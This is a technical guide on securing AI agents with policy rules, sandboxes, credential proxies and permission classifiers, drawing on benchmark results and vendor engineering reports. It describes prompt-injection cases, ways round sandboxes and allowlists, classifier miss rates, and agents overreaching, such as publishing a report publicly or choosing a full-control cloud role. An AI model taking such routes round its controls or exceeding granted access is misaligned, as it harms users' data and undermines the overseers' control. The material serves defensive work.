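Enforcement sometimes increased task success. In τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, the agent talks to a simulated customer and must follow a long policy on bookings, refunds and payments. The researchers translated the airline and retail policies into Datalog and tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, keeping the written policy in the prompt throughout. With enforcement, average success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks, though Gemini did slightly worse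 on airline tasks. In 24 cases, the retail rules stopped the agent from sending a refund to the wrong place.

The difference between the benchmarks is partly due to how they are scored. τ²-bench compares the final database with the correct one, so an agent that breaks the policy often fails the task as well. The scoring still misses some violations. In 17 of 1,368 retail runs without enforcement, the agent looked up products before verifying the customer's identity, and 13 of those runs received full marks.

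### Planning before reading

CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, addresses the same problem by keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans the agent's actions. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes how it grew out of his earlier proposal to use two models. In CaMeL, a privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and extracts values such as an email address. Injected text can't add a step to the plan because the privileged model never reads that text.

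An attacker can corrupt a value that an agent passes to a tool. If a user asks the agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes, an attacker who can edit the notes can substitute another address. Willison's original Dual LLM design had this flaw. CaMeL addresses it with an interpreter that runs the agent's plan and tags every value with its source and who may read it. A policy rule can then allow emails to trusted addresses automatically and require the user's approval for any others.

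For the refund agent, the plan might be to read the ticket, extract the complaint, look up the order, refund it if the goods arrived broken, and reply. White text in the ticket could not add a second refund to this plan. But a customer can falsely claim that the kettle arrived cracked, and the agent will take the branch that issues the refund. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to teams of agents, calls this *branch steering* and doesn't count it as a breach, because the plan already contained both branches.

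A fixed plan also works poorly when the steps only become clear during the task. According to *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), separating planning from data is fundamentally limited for tasks whose required actions are written in untrusted data, such as following the instructions in a document.

Writing the plan first allows a check that call-by-call rules can't make. Suppose the shop requires a confirmation email after every refund. An agent breaks this rule by omitting a call, so the engine has nothing to block. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a step that checks CaMeL's whole plan before any of it runs. The check turns the plan into a diagram of all the paths it could take and searches for one that breaks a rule, such as a path that issues a refund and ends without an email. If it finds one, it describes the path to the planning model, which tries to repair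 the plan. The diagram simplifies loops, so the check can reject a safe plan.

### When blocking a call helps the agent succeed

Refusing some of an agent's actions can make it more successful. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) studied why in *Reason Less, Verify More*, using the airline tasks of τ²-bench. The benchmark's tools accept any properly formed call, even one that the airline's policy forbids. An agent can therefore cancel a non-refundable booking, receive no error and report success. In GPT-4o mini, the budget model they tested, 78% of failures were policy violations that produced no error. Refusing such a call before it runs leaves the booking intact and gives the agent another chance.

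The researchers wrote four checks, which they call gates. Each is a short piece of code that reads the proposed call and the database and uses no model. On 50 tasks with five attempts each, the gates raised success from 29.6% to 42.0%. A repeat with 15 new attempts per task gave nearly the same gain. The share of tasks that succeeded in all five attempts rose more, from 8% to 26%.

Not all of the gates were good. Reddy and colleagues compared each refusal with the correct solution to the task:

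| Gate | What it blocks | Refusals | Correct refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation eligibility | Cancelling a booking that doesn't qualify | 161 | 161 |
| Read before write | Changing a record the agent hasn't read | 90 | 70 |
| Baggage allowance | Mispricing or removing bags against policy | 42 | 2 |
| Passenger count | Changing the number of passengers | 9 | 9 |

The cancellation gate accounted for nearly all the gain. In one task, the customer gives false information to obtain a cancellation that the policy forbids. Versions with the gate solved this task in all 16 attempts, while versions without the gate solved it at most once, because the gate checks the booking rather than what the customer says. The baggage gate was wrong 40 times out of 42, and because it is ordinary code, it will make the same mistakes every time.

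The gates did not help where the tools already enforced the policy. In the benchmark's retail tasks, a forbidden cancellation produces an error and changes nothing. With gates, the success rate on eight tasks fell from 62.5% to 57.8%. The drop could be chance, though a bug in one rule explains much of it. On another benchmark, BFCL, the gate never triggered in 200 tests. At the shop, a rule against paying another card would add little, because the payment service already refuses such requests.

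The agent also doesn't always find a better way after a refusal. In one airline task, the same gate repeatedly blocked the agent, which failed all five attempts. The gates also improved the stronger GPT-5.2, from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers ran that test only once and call the result only suggestive.

The gates were written and tested on the same tasks, so the gain might be smaller on new tasks. The experiment also didn't test whether stating the rules more forcefully in the prompt would work as well. The code lets a call through if a gate crashes, which avoids wrongful refusals in an experiment, but a shop would want a crashed refund check to deny the refund.

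### Who writes the rules

A policy must first be turned into rules. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to draft them, while *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) uses rules written by hand.

| | ActGov | ToolGuardian |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules | GPT-5.5 drafts them over ten rounds, and administrators review them | People |
| How they check the rules | A solver searches for cases that break fixed safety requirements | Labelled test cases |
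| What is left to a model while the agent runs | Filling in facts, such as whether an argument came from untrusted text | Nothing, in the version with logical rules |
| Size of the test | 629 cases on AgentDojo and 560 on AgentDyn, half of them held back for testing | 16 tools and 20 scenarios |

In ActGov, the solver looks for any combination of facts that the draft rules would handle in a way that violates a safety requirement. If it finds one, the model revises the rules. Once it finds none, the rules are consistent with the requirements in every case the system can represent. The solver doesn't check whether the facts themselves are correct, so if the model labels an address as coming from the user when it came from an injected email, the rules will give the wrong answer even though their logic is sound.

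ActGov stopped every attack in the AgentDojo test cases with four models. The agents completed 61% to 76% of harmless tasks, compared with 65% to 88% without it. On AgentDyn, which has longer and less predictable tasks, at most 0.7% of attacks succeeded. Zhang and colleagues also ran their own adaptation of CaMeL, which completed 18% to 31% of harmless tasks on AgentDojo and none on AgentDyn. Because they built a competing system, their adaptation may not show CaMeL at its best, but the result fits the known weakness of plans made in advance.

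ActGov's rules did not transfer to unfamiliar tasks. An agent completed only 10% of harmless AgentDyn tasks with rules developed on AgentDojo, compared with 60% with rules developed on AgentDyn. No attack succeeded under the AgentDojo rules, but only because they blocked nearly everything. A company that connects such an agent to new tools should expect to develop the rules again.

ToolGuardian's small test is more useful for comparing ways of applying a policy than for estimating how well the system would work in a real company. Hand-written logical rules, ordinary program code and a language model given the full policy all judged the 20 scenarios correctly. Ravindran and Deochake designed the scenarios together with the rules, so the perfect scores show little more than that each version worked as intended.

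Removing parts of the policy gave more useful results. Without its rules on combinations, the program code still judged all the single-step scenarios correctly but let through four harmful multi-step ones. In one harmful combination, the agent reads customer records with a database tool and then updates an outside project page with another tool, although each tool is harmless alone. The language model's score fell from 20 to 15 when the researchers removed the explicit rules from its prompt, though it still had all the facts.

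### Objections to written rules

No policy covers everything. In one AgentDojo task, a user wanted a hotel below a certain price, and injected text told the agent to book the most expensive one in Paris for the same dates. The finer rules let the booking through in a few runs because none of them dealt with price. Default-deny would not have helped, since the agent was supposed to book a hotel. The operator can add a price rule afterwards, and it will then apply every time. Adding a rule doesn't work for requirements that can't be reduced to recorded facts, such as "be generous to customers who have had a bad week".

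Having a model write the rules saves effort but introduces mistakes. Palumbo and colleagues had a model translate the airline policy into Datalog five times and tested each version on three new tasks, with five attempts per task. Two versions matched the hand-written rules by succeeding in all 15 attempts, but the worst succeeded in only 10. It failed one task all five times because it blocked a legitimate cancellation. The original policy requires a covered reason, such as illness, only when the customer is relying on travel insurance, but the translated rules required one for every cancellation.

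The translation had passed a check in which the researchers compared each draft's verdicts with a model's judgement on recorded conversations, and the two agreed completely. But every cancellation in the recordings was one the agent should not have made, so a rule that blocked all cancellations looked perfect. The shop can avoid this by testing draft rules on past tickets that include refunds its staff rightly approved. It also needs tickets that staff rightly refused, to catch rules that are too permissive. A model's approval is weaker evidence, especially when the same model does the translating and the judging, as it did in this study.

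A call can also satisfy every rule and still be a mistake, as when the agent refunds a kettle that was never cracked. Ravindran and Deochake write that "determinism is not the same as correctness". The daily cap limits the cost of such mistakes, but to catch more of them, the shop would need a person or a second model to judge whether the customer's story is believable.

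## Isolating the agent's files, programs and network

Suppose the shop wants its refund agent to examine the photos and documents that customers attach to their claims, and gives it a tool that runs scripts written by the model. The policy engine receives one call, "run script", and can't reliably predict which files and network addresses the script will try to access. A *sandbox* limits what the running code can access. The operating system, or a layer beneath it, blocks files and connections outside those limits, whatever the script contains.

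According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, a sandbox has to isolate both files and the network. Without a limit on the network, a script can send out any secret it reads. It can also get around a network limit if its file access is unrestricted, by tampering with other software on the machine.

### What each layer restricts

A program must request every file and network connection it opens from the *kernel*, the core of the operating system. Types of isolation differ mainly in which kernel receives the request and what the request passes through first.

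An operating-system sandbox restricts a program that runs directly on the user's machine. On a Mac, a built-in feature called Seatbelt makes the kernel check each request against a set of rules. On Linux, a tool called bubblewrap starts the program with its own view of the file system, containing only the folders someone has chosen to include. According to *Secure agent setup*, the open-source project Apache Magpie's guide to its own configuration, a script that tries to read a forbidden credentials file on a Mac typically gets the error "Operation not permitted". On Linux it gets "No such file or directory", because the file doesn't exist in the script's view of the machine.

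A *container* gives its programs a separate view of files, processes and the network, but their requests still go to the host machine's kernel. A flaw in that kernel could let malicious code escape. *gVisor* reduces this risk by intercepting the requests and handling most of them itself, so the code would have to get past gVisor before it could attack the host's kernel. A *virtual machine* has its own complete kernel, and a program called a *hypervisor* separates it from the host.

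Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* compares their costs:

| Type | What separates the code from the host | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox | Rules applied by the host's own kernel | Very small |
| Container | A separate view of files, processes and network | Small |
| gVisor | A program that handles most kernel requests | None for pure calculation; about 2 times slower for simple requests; up to 10 to 200 times slower when code opens and closes many files |
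| Virtual machine | A second kernel and a hypervisor | Large, though Firecracker, a stripped-down type, starts in under 125 milliseconds |

A virtual machine is not automatically safer than gVisor. Its strength depends on the hypervisor and on the code that imitates hardware devices.

The operator also decides which folders to *mount* (make visible inside the sandbox) and what the agent may do with them. Anthropic's desktop agent, Claude Cowork, offers read-only access, full access, and a mode in which the agent can edit files but not delete them. Read-only access protects files from damage but not from theft, so Anthropic suggests copying in only the files the task needs. A link inside a permitted folder can point to a file outside it, so the software has to work out where the link leads before deciding whether to allow access.

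An *egress control* limits what may leave the sandbox over the network, and where it may go. In a strong arrangement, the sandbox has no network connection of its own, only a channel to a *proxy*, a program outside the sandbox that forwards permitted requests. The proxy usually checks the requested domain against an *allowlist*, a list of approved domains.

A limit on network access has to work even on programs that ignore it. David Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* describes how OpenAI's first attempt for its coding agent failed to do this. It changed the settings that programs read when they connect to the internet, so that common developer tools would fail to connect. But a program could ignore those settings and open a connection directly, and some harmless programs did so just because of how they were written. Wiesen calls this protection "advisory".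 The replacement runs the agent's commands under a separate Windows user account, and the Windows firewall blocks that account's outgoing traffic. Installing it requires administrator rights, which OpenAI had hoped to avoid, but the firewall couldn't distinguish the agent's commands from the developer's while both used the same account.

### Anthropic's designs for three kinds of user

Anthropic chose a different type of isolation for each of its three main agent products, depending partly on whether the user could judge what the agent was about to do.

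| | Code run by claude.ai | Claude Code | Claude Cowork, original design |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Someone using the chat service | A developer who can read commands | An office worker who may not be able to |
| Isolation | A temporary gVisor container on Anthropic's servers | Seatbelt or bubblewrap on the developer's machine | A virtual machine on the worker's computer |
| What the agent's code can reach | Files in that session | Most files for reading, the project folder for writing, and approved domains | The folders the user selects |
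| What remains at risk | Anthropic's servers and other customers' data, if the container fails | The project, and any secret the code can read and send out | Everything in those folders, and any outside service the user connects |

The chat service's container can't reach the user's computer and disappears after the session, so it can do little damage but is also less useful. Most of Anthropic's security work before launch went into protecting its own servers and keeping customers isolated from one another, as it would for any online service that runs strangers' code.

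Claude Code needs access to the developer's files and tools. It launched without a sandbox and asked permission before it wrote a file, ran a command or used the network. Developers soon began approving these requests without much attention, so Anthropic added a sandbox where Claude Code can run commands without asking. In Anthropic's internal use, permission prompts fell by 84%. That figure doesn't measure harm, and Anthropic hasn't published the number of sessions behind it or incident counts from before and after the change.

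The benefit also depends on developers switching the sandbox on. In Claude Code it is off by default, according to Anthropic's current documentation. The sandbox covers shell commands but not the agent's own file and web tools, which follow separate permission rules. It also doesn't cover MCP servers on the same machine, which run with the user's full access. Commands inside the sandbox can read credential files unless the user has listed those files as protected. If the sandbox can't start because a component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it. When the sandbox blocks a command, the model may request a retry outside it, and in some modes the retry doesn't need a person's approval. An organisation can close these last two gaps with settings that prevent Claude Code from starting without the sandbox and make it ignore requests to run commands outside it.

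Office workers needed stricter isolation because Anthropic couldn't expect them to judge whether a shell command was safe. In Cowork's original design, the whole agent, including the agent loop, ran inside a virtual machine. No program outside the machine had the authority to grant an exception, so neither a persuasive injected instruction nor a tired user could lift the restrictions.

Running the agent loop inside the virtual machine made Cowork unreliable, because if the machine failed to start, the agent couldn't answer the user or help find the problem. Anthropic moved the loop onto the host computer and left only code execution in the virtual machine. It also moved the local MCP servers to the host, since they had been hard to audit and sometimes needed databases or other programs there.

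Anthropic describes the effect on security as minimal, because the virtual machine still contains any code the agent runs. But by June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*, the agent's file reads, file edits and web fetches also ran on the host, where the application's own permission checks controlled them. Checks written by Anthropic had therefore replaced the hypervisor as the limit on those actions. The change may well have been worth it for reliability, but it gave up some protection.

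According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, Cowork sessions now run in the cloud by default, though existing desktop installations keep the local design. Each cloud session gets a temporary sandbox, and all its traffic passes through a proxy that the sandbox can't reconfigure. The agent can open local files only through the desktop app, which must be online, and only in folders the user has connected. Running in the cloud keeps the agent's code off the user's computer, but Anthropic's servers now process any local file the agent opens.

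### How OpenAI's Codex is sandboxed by default

Codex starts with its sandbox on and the network off. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* lists the same underlying tools that Claude Code uses (Seatbelt on Macs and bubblewrap on Linux), plus *seccomp*, which restricts which requests a program can make to the Linux kernel. Codex can read files almost anywhere on the machine but can write only in the current project and temporary folders, and it asks before going beyond these limits. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, programs the agent starts, such as test runners and package installers, inherit the same limits.

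Even inside the project, Codex can't change its own configuration or the version-control records. Claude Code's sandbox protects a similar list of files. Both restrictions serve the old requirement that a reference monitor be tamper-proof.

The defaults matter most for developers who never open the settings. Codex starts with a sandbox that has no network access, while Claude Code starts with permission prompts and no sandbox. But switching on network access in Codex gives commands unrestricted access to the internet unless the user also switches on a separate proxy feature, which blocks every outside domain the user hasn't added.

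The cloud version of Codex runs a set-up phase before the agent starts work. This phase downloads the software the project requires, using any secrets it needs. Codex then removes the secrets and starts the agent offline by default.

### Keeping credentials outside the sandbox

Removing secrets before the agent starts works only if the agent won't need them later. If the agent will need a credential, the operator can keep it behind a gateway outside the sandbox.

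Anthropic rebuilt one of its services around this arrangement. Managed Agents runs long tasks for business customers, and at first its harness, its credentials and the code written by the model all shared one container. A prompt injection had only to persuade the model to read its own surroundings. In Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, the engineers call narrower tokens an obvious remedy but point out that choosing a token's scope means guessing what a model can't do with it, and models keep getting more capable. They moved the credentials out instead. A request for an outside service now works like this:

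1. The model calls a tool, and the harness passes the call to a proxy with a token that identifies the session.
2. The proxy uses the session token to fetch the right credential from a vault.
3. The proxy calls the outside service and returns the result.

Neither the harness nor the sandbox receives the credential. The security company Pluto Security tested the service in April 2026 and judged this to be its strongest security property. It also found that the agent could read anything stored in its environment, including mounted files and its instructions, so a customer who pastes a password into the instructions exposes it to the agent.

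Hiding a credential doesn't stop the agent from using it. If the shop's scripts could reach the payment service through such a proxy, a malicious script could issue refunds without ever seeing the token, so the shop would still need its $100 and $2,000 caps. The proxy can also apply its own limits. In the web version of Claude Code, a proxy attaches the real credential only after checking that the agent is sending its changes to the agreed code repository and branch.

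On a developer's own computer, Claude Code can *mask* a credential. Commands in the sandbox receive a placeholder, and the proxy substitutes the real value in requests to approved domains. Masking protects only the credentials the user lists. For a secret inside a longer file, the user also supplies a pattern that identifies it. On Linux, if the pattern matches nothing, commands can read the real file by default. A user who isn't sure of the pattern can block the whole file instead.

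### Where isolation has failed

Anthropic reports that gVisor, seccomp and the hypervisors held up in all three products, and that the flaws were in the software it had written around them.

One group of flaws took effect before any protection began. When a developer opens a project, Claude Code asks whether they trust the folder. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports that the program had processed material from the folder before the developer answered. In the most direct case, a developer who only wanted to review someone else's code could end up running that person's commands. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025), an entry in a Spanish public catalogue of software flaws, describes a flaw of this kind and rates it 8.7 out of 10. Anthropic fixed each flaw by making Claude Code wait until the developer had accepted the prompt before reading the project's settings.

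The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-59532 Detail* describes a flaw in how some early versions of Codex limited where the model could write files. These versions could treat a folder chosen by the model as the writable area, even if it lay outside the folder where the user had started the session. The model could therefore influence a limit that was supposed to hold regardless of what it did. The flaw didn't affect the block on network access, and OpenAI fixed it in version 0.39.0.

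In a third case, files could leave even though the egress control followed its rules exactly. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers to function, so its allowlist included their domain. But the same domain accepts file uploads to any Anthropic account. Someone outside the company showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could lead the agent to upload other files from the folder to an attacker's account. The proxy let the upload through because the destination was on the allowlist.

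Anthropic added a proxy inside the virtual machine that passes a request to that domain only if the request carries the session's own token. Anthropic couldn't make this check on its servers because a request from Cowork looks the same there as one from any other customer.

### What approving a domain allows

Anthropic now regards each domain on its allowlist as permission to use every function reachable there. It had previously thought of the list as places the agent could talk to. Suppose the shop approves a large code-hosting site so that its scripts can download a library for reading photos. Anyone with an account can publish files on that site, so the shop has also approved a way to publish its customers' documents.

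Many useful domains have this problem. Apache Magpie's guide acknowledges that its allowlist includes github.com and Google's programming interfaces, and that the sandbox doesn't stop a command from sending data to them. The project relies partly on asking a person to confirm certain actions, but the guide warns that a determined attacker can get around those prompts.

For each domain on the list, the operator can check whether a stranger with an account at the same service could receive files or messages through it. If so, the proxy has to check which account a request uses and what the request does, as well as the domain's name. This usually requires decrypting the traffic, which the standard proxy in Claude Code doesn't do. It relies on the domain name that the program supplies, and Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox may be able to exploit this to reach domains that aren't on the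 list.

The enforced list may also be longer than the one the operator wrote. When Pluto Security allowed a test agent in Managed Agents to reach a single domain, it found six more in the token that controlled the agent's traffic. Five were Anthropic's own or handled feature settings, and the sixth belonged to an error-reporting service. The platform probably needs them to operate, and Managed Agents may have changed since April. Still, by Anthropic's reasoning, an operator would have to consider what each of the six can receive.

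### What isolation costs

Much of the start-up delay depends on when the operator creates the sandbox. In the first version of Managed Agents, every session waited for its container, even if it never ran any code. After Anthropic moved the harness out of the container, it could wait to create a container until the model asked for one. The median wait for the first piece of output fell by about 60%, and the 95th-percentile wait fell by more than 90%. The refund agent could also start faster this way, since most tickets have no attachment and would never need a sandbox.

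Some software doesn't work inside a sandbox. In Claude Code, most database programs fail even when their server is on the allowlist, because they don't send their traffic through the proxy. Docker, a widely used tool for running containers, fails too. Users can exempt a command from the sandbox, but it then runs with their full access. If that command runs a script the agent can edit, the agent can run anything outside the sandbox by editing the script. Allowing one more folder or domain is safer when that is enough to make the command work.

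Isolation also hides the agent from a company's own security software. Many companies install *endpoint detection and response* (EDR) tools on staff computers to watch for suspicious activity, but Cowork's virtual machine appears to these tools as a single process whose contents they can't inspect. Anthropic lets administrators export event logs, but concedes that this isn't the same as live monitoring. In June 2026, Cowork's activity didn't appear in Anthropic's audit logs or in its Compliance API, which business customers use to retrieve records. By October the Compliance API covered it. EDR tools still can't monitor sessions that have moved to the cloud, because the work no longer happens on the customer's computers.

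The customer therefore depends on the agent's supplier for the records it needs to monitor that agent. A company that can't accept this could run an agent in a virtual machine that the company manages and install its monitoring software inside, but it would have to maintain both the machine and the software.

### An order of choices

The safest arrangement that still lets the agent do its job is usually the one with the least network access. An operator can start at the top of this list and move down only when the task requires it:

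1. **No code.** If fixed tools can do the job, leave out the tool that runs scripts.
2. **Code with no network.** The harness copies the necessary files into the sandbox and collects the results.
3. **Network during set-up only.** A separate phase installs software before the agent starts, as in the cloud version of Codex.
4. **Single requests through an outside tool.** A program outside the sandbox holds the credential and makes one kind of request for the agent.
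5. **A short allowlist with checks on each request.** The proxy examines the account and the operation as well as the domain.
6. **A short allowlist of domains only.** This is reasonable if the listed domains can't receive data for strangers, or if the sandbox contains nothing worth stealing.

The shop's attachment scripts need only the second arrangement. For each ticket, the harness can start a container without a network connection, mount the customer's attachment read-only, provide a temporary folder for results and delete everything afterwards. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends separate environments for users who must not share data, and a fresh container per ticket provides this separation. Because the files come from strangers, gVisor is worth its overhead, which will barely slow a script that opens one photo.

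If the shop later wants the agent to check whether a parcel has arrived, it can use the fourth arrangement. A small program outside the sandbox would accept a tracking number, look it up on the courier's website and return the delivery status. The scripts would still have no network access, so nobody would have to consider what else they could do on that website.

Isolating a script doesn't make its output trustworthy, because a customer's photo can contain an injected instruction that ends up in the output. The policy engine has to mark the output as tainted, just as it marks the ticket.

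## Reviewing risky actions before they run

Neither the policy engine nor the sandbox can check whether a customer's story is believable, so some requests also need a reviewer before they run. The reviewer can be a person who approves every call, a person who sees only plans or steps that are hard to undo, or an action classifier.

The choice of which actions need approval determines how much a person has to read. A person who approves everything sees roughly 1,000 requests a day, because there are 330 tickets with at least three calls each, plus about 17 refunds. At ten seconds per request, that takes nearly three hours. A person who approves only refunds could spend two minutes on each and finish in just over half an hour.

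| Reviewer | Requests a day | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person asked about every call | About 1,000 | May know things that aren't in the ticket | Stops reading |
| A person asked only about refunds | About 17 | Has time to check each claim | Never sees an email that leaks an address |
| An action classifier | About 1,000 | Doesn't get tired | Has to guess what the shop would permit |

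### Approval fatigue

*Approval fatigue* is the loss of attention that comes from approving one harmless request after another. Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026, the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). When the agent presents plans for approval instead, users reject 39% of them.

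A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most prompts are for harmless commands and even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. The figure for plans is also hard to compare, because a Claude Code user who wants a plan changed has to decline it first. Many rejections are therefore probably about design rather than safety, though they do suggest that people read the plans.

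Users' efforts to avoid permission prompts are stronger evidence of fatigue. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to cover almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off.

For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. Nearly half (47.7%) said they read permission requests carefully, about a third skim them, and a fifth approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". People tend to overstate their diligence, so the share who read carefully is probably lower.

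If a reviewer's attention is limited, each extra prompt leaves less of it for the others. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a reviewer asked five times with one on the three-hundredth routine approval. The second reviewer sees more of the agent's actions but is more likely to approve a harmful one. This result comes from a mathematical model of fatigue, not from observing people, but it is still a reason to remove prompts about harmless actions. Anthropic did this with sandboxing, which cut its internal prompts by 84%. Attackers may also exploit fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers.

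### How auto mode decides

Claude Code's *auto mode* replaces most permission prompts with an action classifier. Anthropic made it the default for many customers in August 2026, and has since extended this to terminal sessions on every plan. Anthropic's *permission modes*, part of the Claude Code documentation, and the company's earlier engineering article describe how it handles a proposed action:

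1. Fixed rules come first. The user or an administrator can write rules that allow certain commands, deny them, or always send them to a person. Claude Code also allows some kinds of low-risk action, such as reading project files, without calling the classifier.
2. A fast filter checks what remains. The classifier answers only "block" or "allow", and its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
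3. If the filter would block the action, the classifier looks at it again and reasons in writing before it decides.
4. If the second check also goes against the action, the action doesn't run. The agent receives a reason, and can try a safer route or ask the user.
5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

In Anthropic's tests, adding the second check to the fast filter cut the share of harmless calls blocked from 8.5% to 0.4% but raised the share of overeager actions missed from 6.6% to 17%. The second check reviews only the actions the filter stopped, so it can wrongly release some of those but can't catch any that the filter let through.

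The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. The agent therefore can't persuade the classifier to approve an action, and an instruction hidden in a web page doesn't reach the classifier. But the classifier sometimes lacks facts it needs. If the agent cancels job "abc123", the classifier can't tell whether that ID came from a search or the agent made it up.

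Much of the classifier's work is deciding what the user has agreed to. If a user tells the agent "you can force-push" (overwrite a project's shared history), the classifier still blocks the action until the user also names the branch. Users can also add limits, such as "don't push". But the classifier rereads these limits from the conversation each time, so a limit may be lost if a long session drops the message that contained it. Anthropic recommends a fixed deny rule for anything that needs a guarantee.

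Anthropic gives examples from its own use of agent actions that auto mode stopped. In one, an agent tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after failing to upload it to an internal drive. In another, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent chose a role with full control of the cloud account.

### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic compared the classifier with people before changing the default. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. The dangerous command never ran, even when a tester approved it.

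The testers refused 143 of the commands, and the classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053. Anthropic also reports that the classifier alone caught 800 and people alone caught 6. The other numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People caught 13.6% of the commands and the classifier caught 89.0%. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. That is 0.6 percentage points more than the classifier alone, but a person would have had to answer a prompt at every step. People also did worse than usual on the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. They caught 6 of these, compared with about 16 if they had refused them at their usual rate.

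Fatigue only partly explains why the testers approved so many dangerous commands. Even early in a session, they refused only about 17% of them, and the rate fell to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The study may have made people look less careful than they are at work. The testers were in a staged environment, with code that wasn't their own and nothing to lose if it broke. A developer whose company's database is at risk might read more carefully, although knowing about the evaluation could also have made the testers more careful. The commands were also "clearly dangerous", which makes them easier for a classifier than cases that depend on what the user meant. Anthropic sells the product and published the study to justify changing its default. Willison pointed out that auto mode would still have let 11% of the commands through.

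Anthropic's data from real use points the same way but is harder to interpret. Among sessions the company's safety system flagged in May and June 2026, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions and can't be applied to sessions in general.

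People did much better in an independent experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants whom the system asked about every action refused those seven 59.6% of the time. The rate varied widely between actions, with 79% refusing a public post announcing that the user was travelling but only 12% refusing a call to the airport to confirm the flight.

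Several differences could explain the gap between 59.6% and 13.6%. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including any amount or recipient. More than a third of the actions were out of bounds, so participants were often reminded to stay alert. Anthropic's testers saw only one bad command per session. Yan's participants also needed no technical knowledge to refuse a $25 lounge pass.

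In Yan's second group, a model allowed eight of the 18 actions by itself and passed the other ten to the person, including all seven that went too far. These participants refused 53.9% of the seven, and chance could explain the difference from the first group. Cutting the prompts from 18 to ten didn't make people stricter, but 18 prompts are probably too few to tire anyone.

A third group wrote standing rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They stopped a smaller share of the overreaching actions than the people who decided each time, by about 20 percentage points. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Yan recruited more people for this group alone after the initial random assignment, which makes the comparison less reliable.

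### The classifier's error rates

The classifier misses an estimated 6% to 81% of harmful actions, depending on the test. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) reported the highest estimate in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, after giving Claude Code deliberately ambiguous requests in the spring of 2026.

| Test | Cases | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overeager actions from real sessions at Anthropic | 52 | 17% | |
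| Ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's employees | 10,000 | | 0.4% |
| Generated attempts to send data out | 1,000 | 5.7% | |
| Attacks designed by Apollo Research | not stated | 12%, then 7% | |
| Dangerous commands in the tester study | 1,053 | 11% | |
| Actions after ambiguous requests (Ji and colleagues) | 253 | 81% | 20% |

The 17% is based on about nine misses, so its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, one user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of changes), and the classifier treated this as consent to a force-push.

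Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting attacks into records of coding sessions. Anthropic studied the successful ones and improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it protects. Apollo then tried a second set that Anthropic had never seen. The improved classifier caught about half of the attacks the old one would have missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one would have caught. The fall from 12% to 7% combines both sets. The result on the unseen set is better evidence, since Anthropic couldn't tune the classifier to it.

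Even with a low false-alarm rate, most of a classifier's blocks can be mistakes. Suppose one call in 1,000 is harmful, and the classifier misses 17% of harmful calls and blocks 0.4% of harmless ones. In 10,000 calls, it would block about eight of the ten harmful calls and about 40 harmless ones, so about five in six blocks would be mistakes.

For the same reason, a count of blocks is weak evidence that a classifier works. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article for Anthropic about its customers, reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a block, and presents this as a sign that the classifier works. That may be true, but if the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless calls, a session of 26 harmless calls would still have about a 10% chance of including a block.

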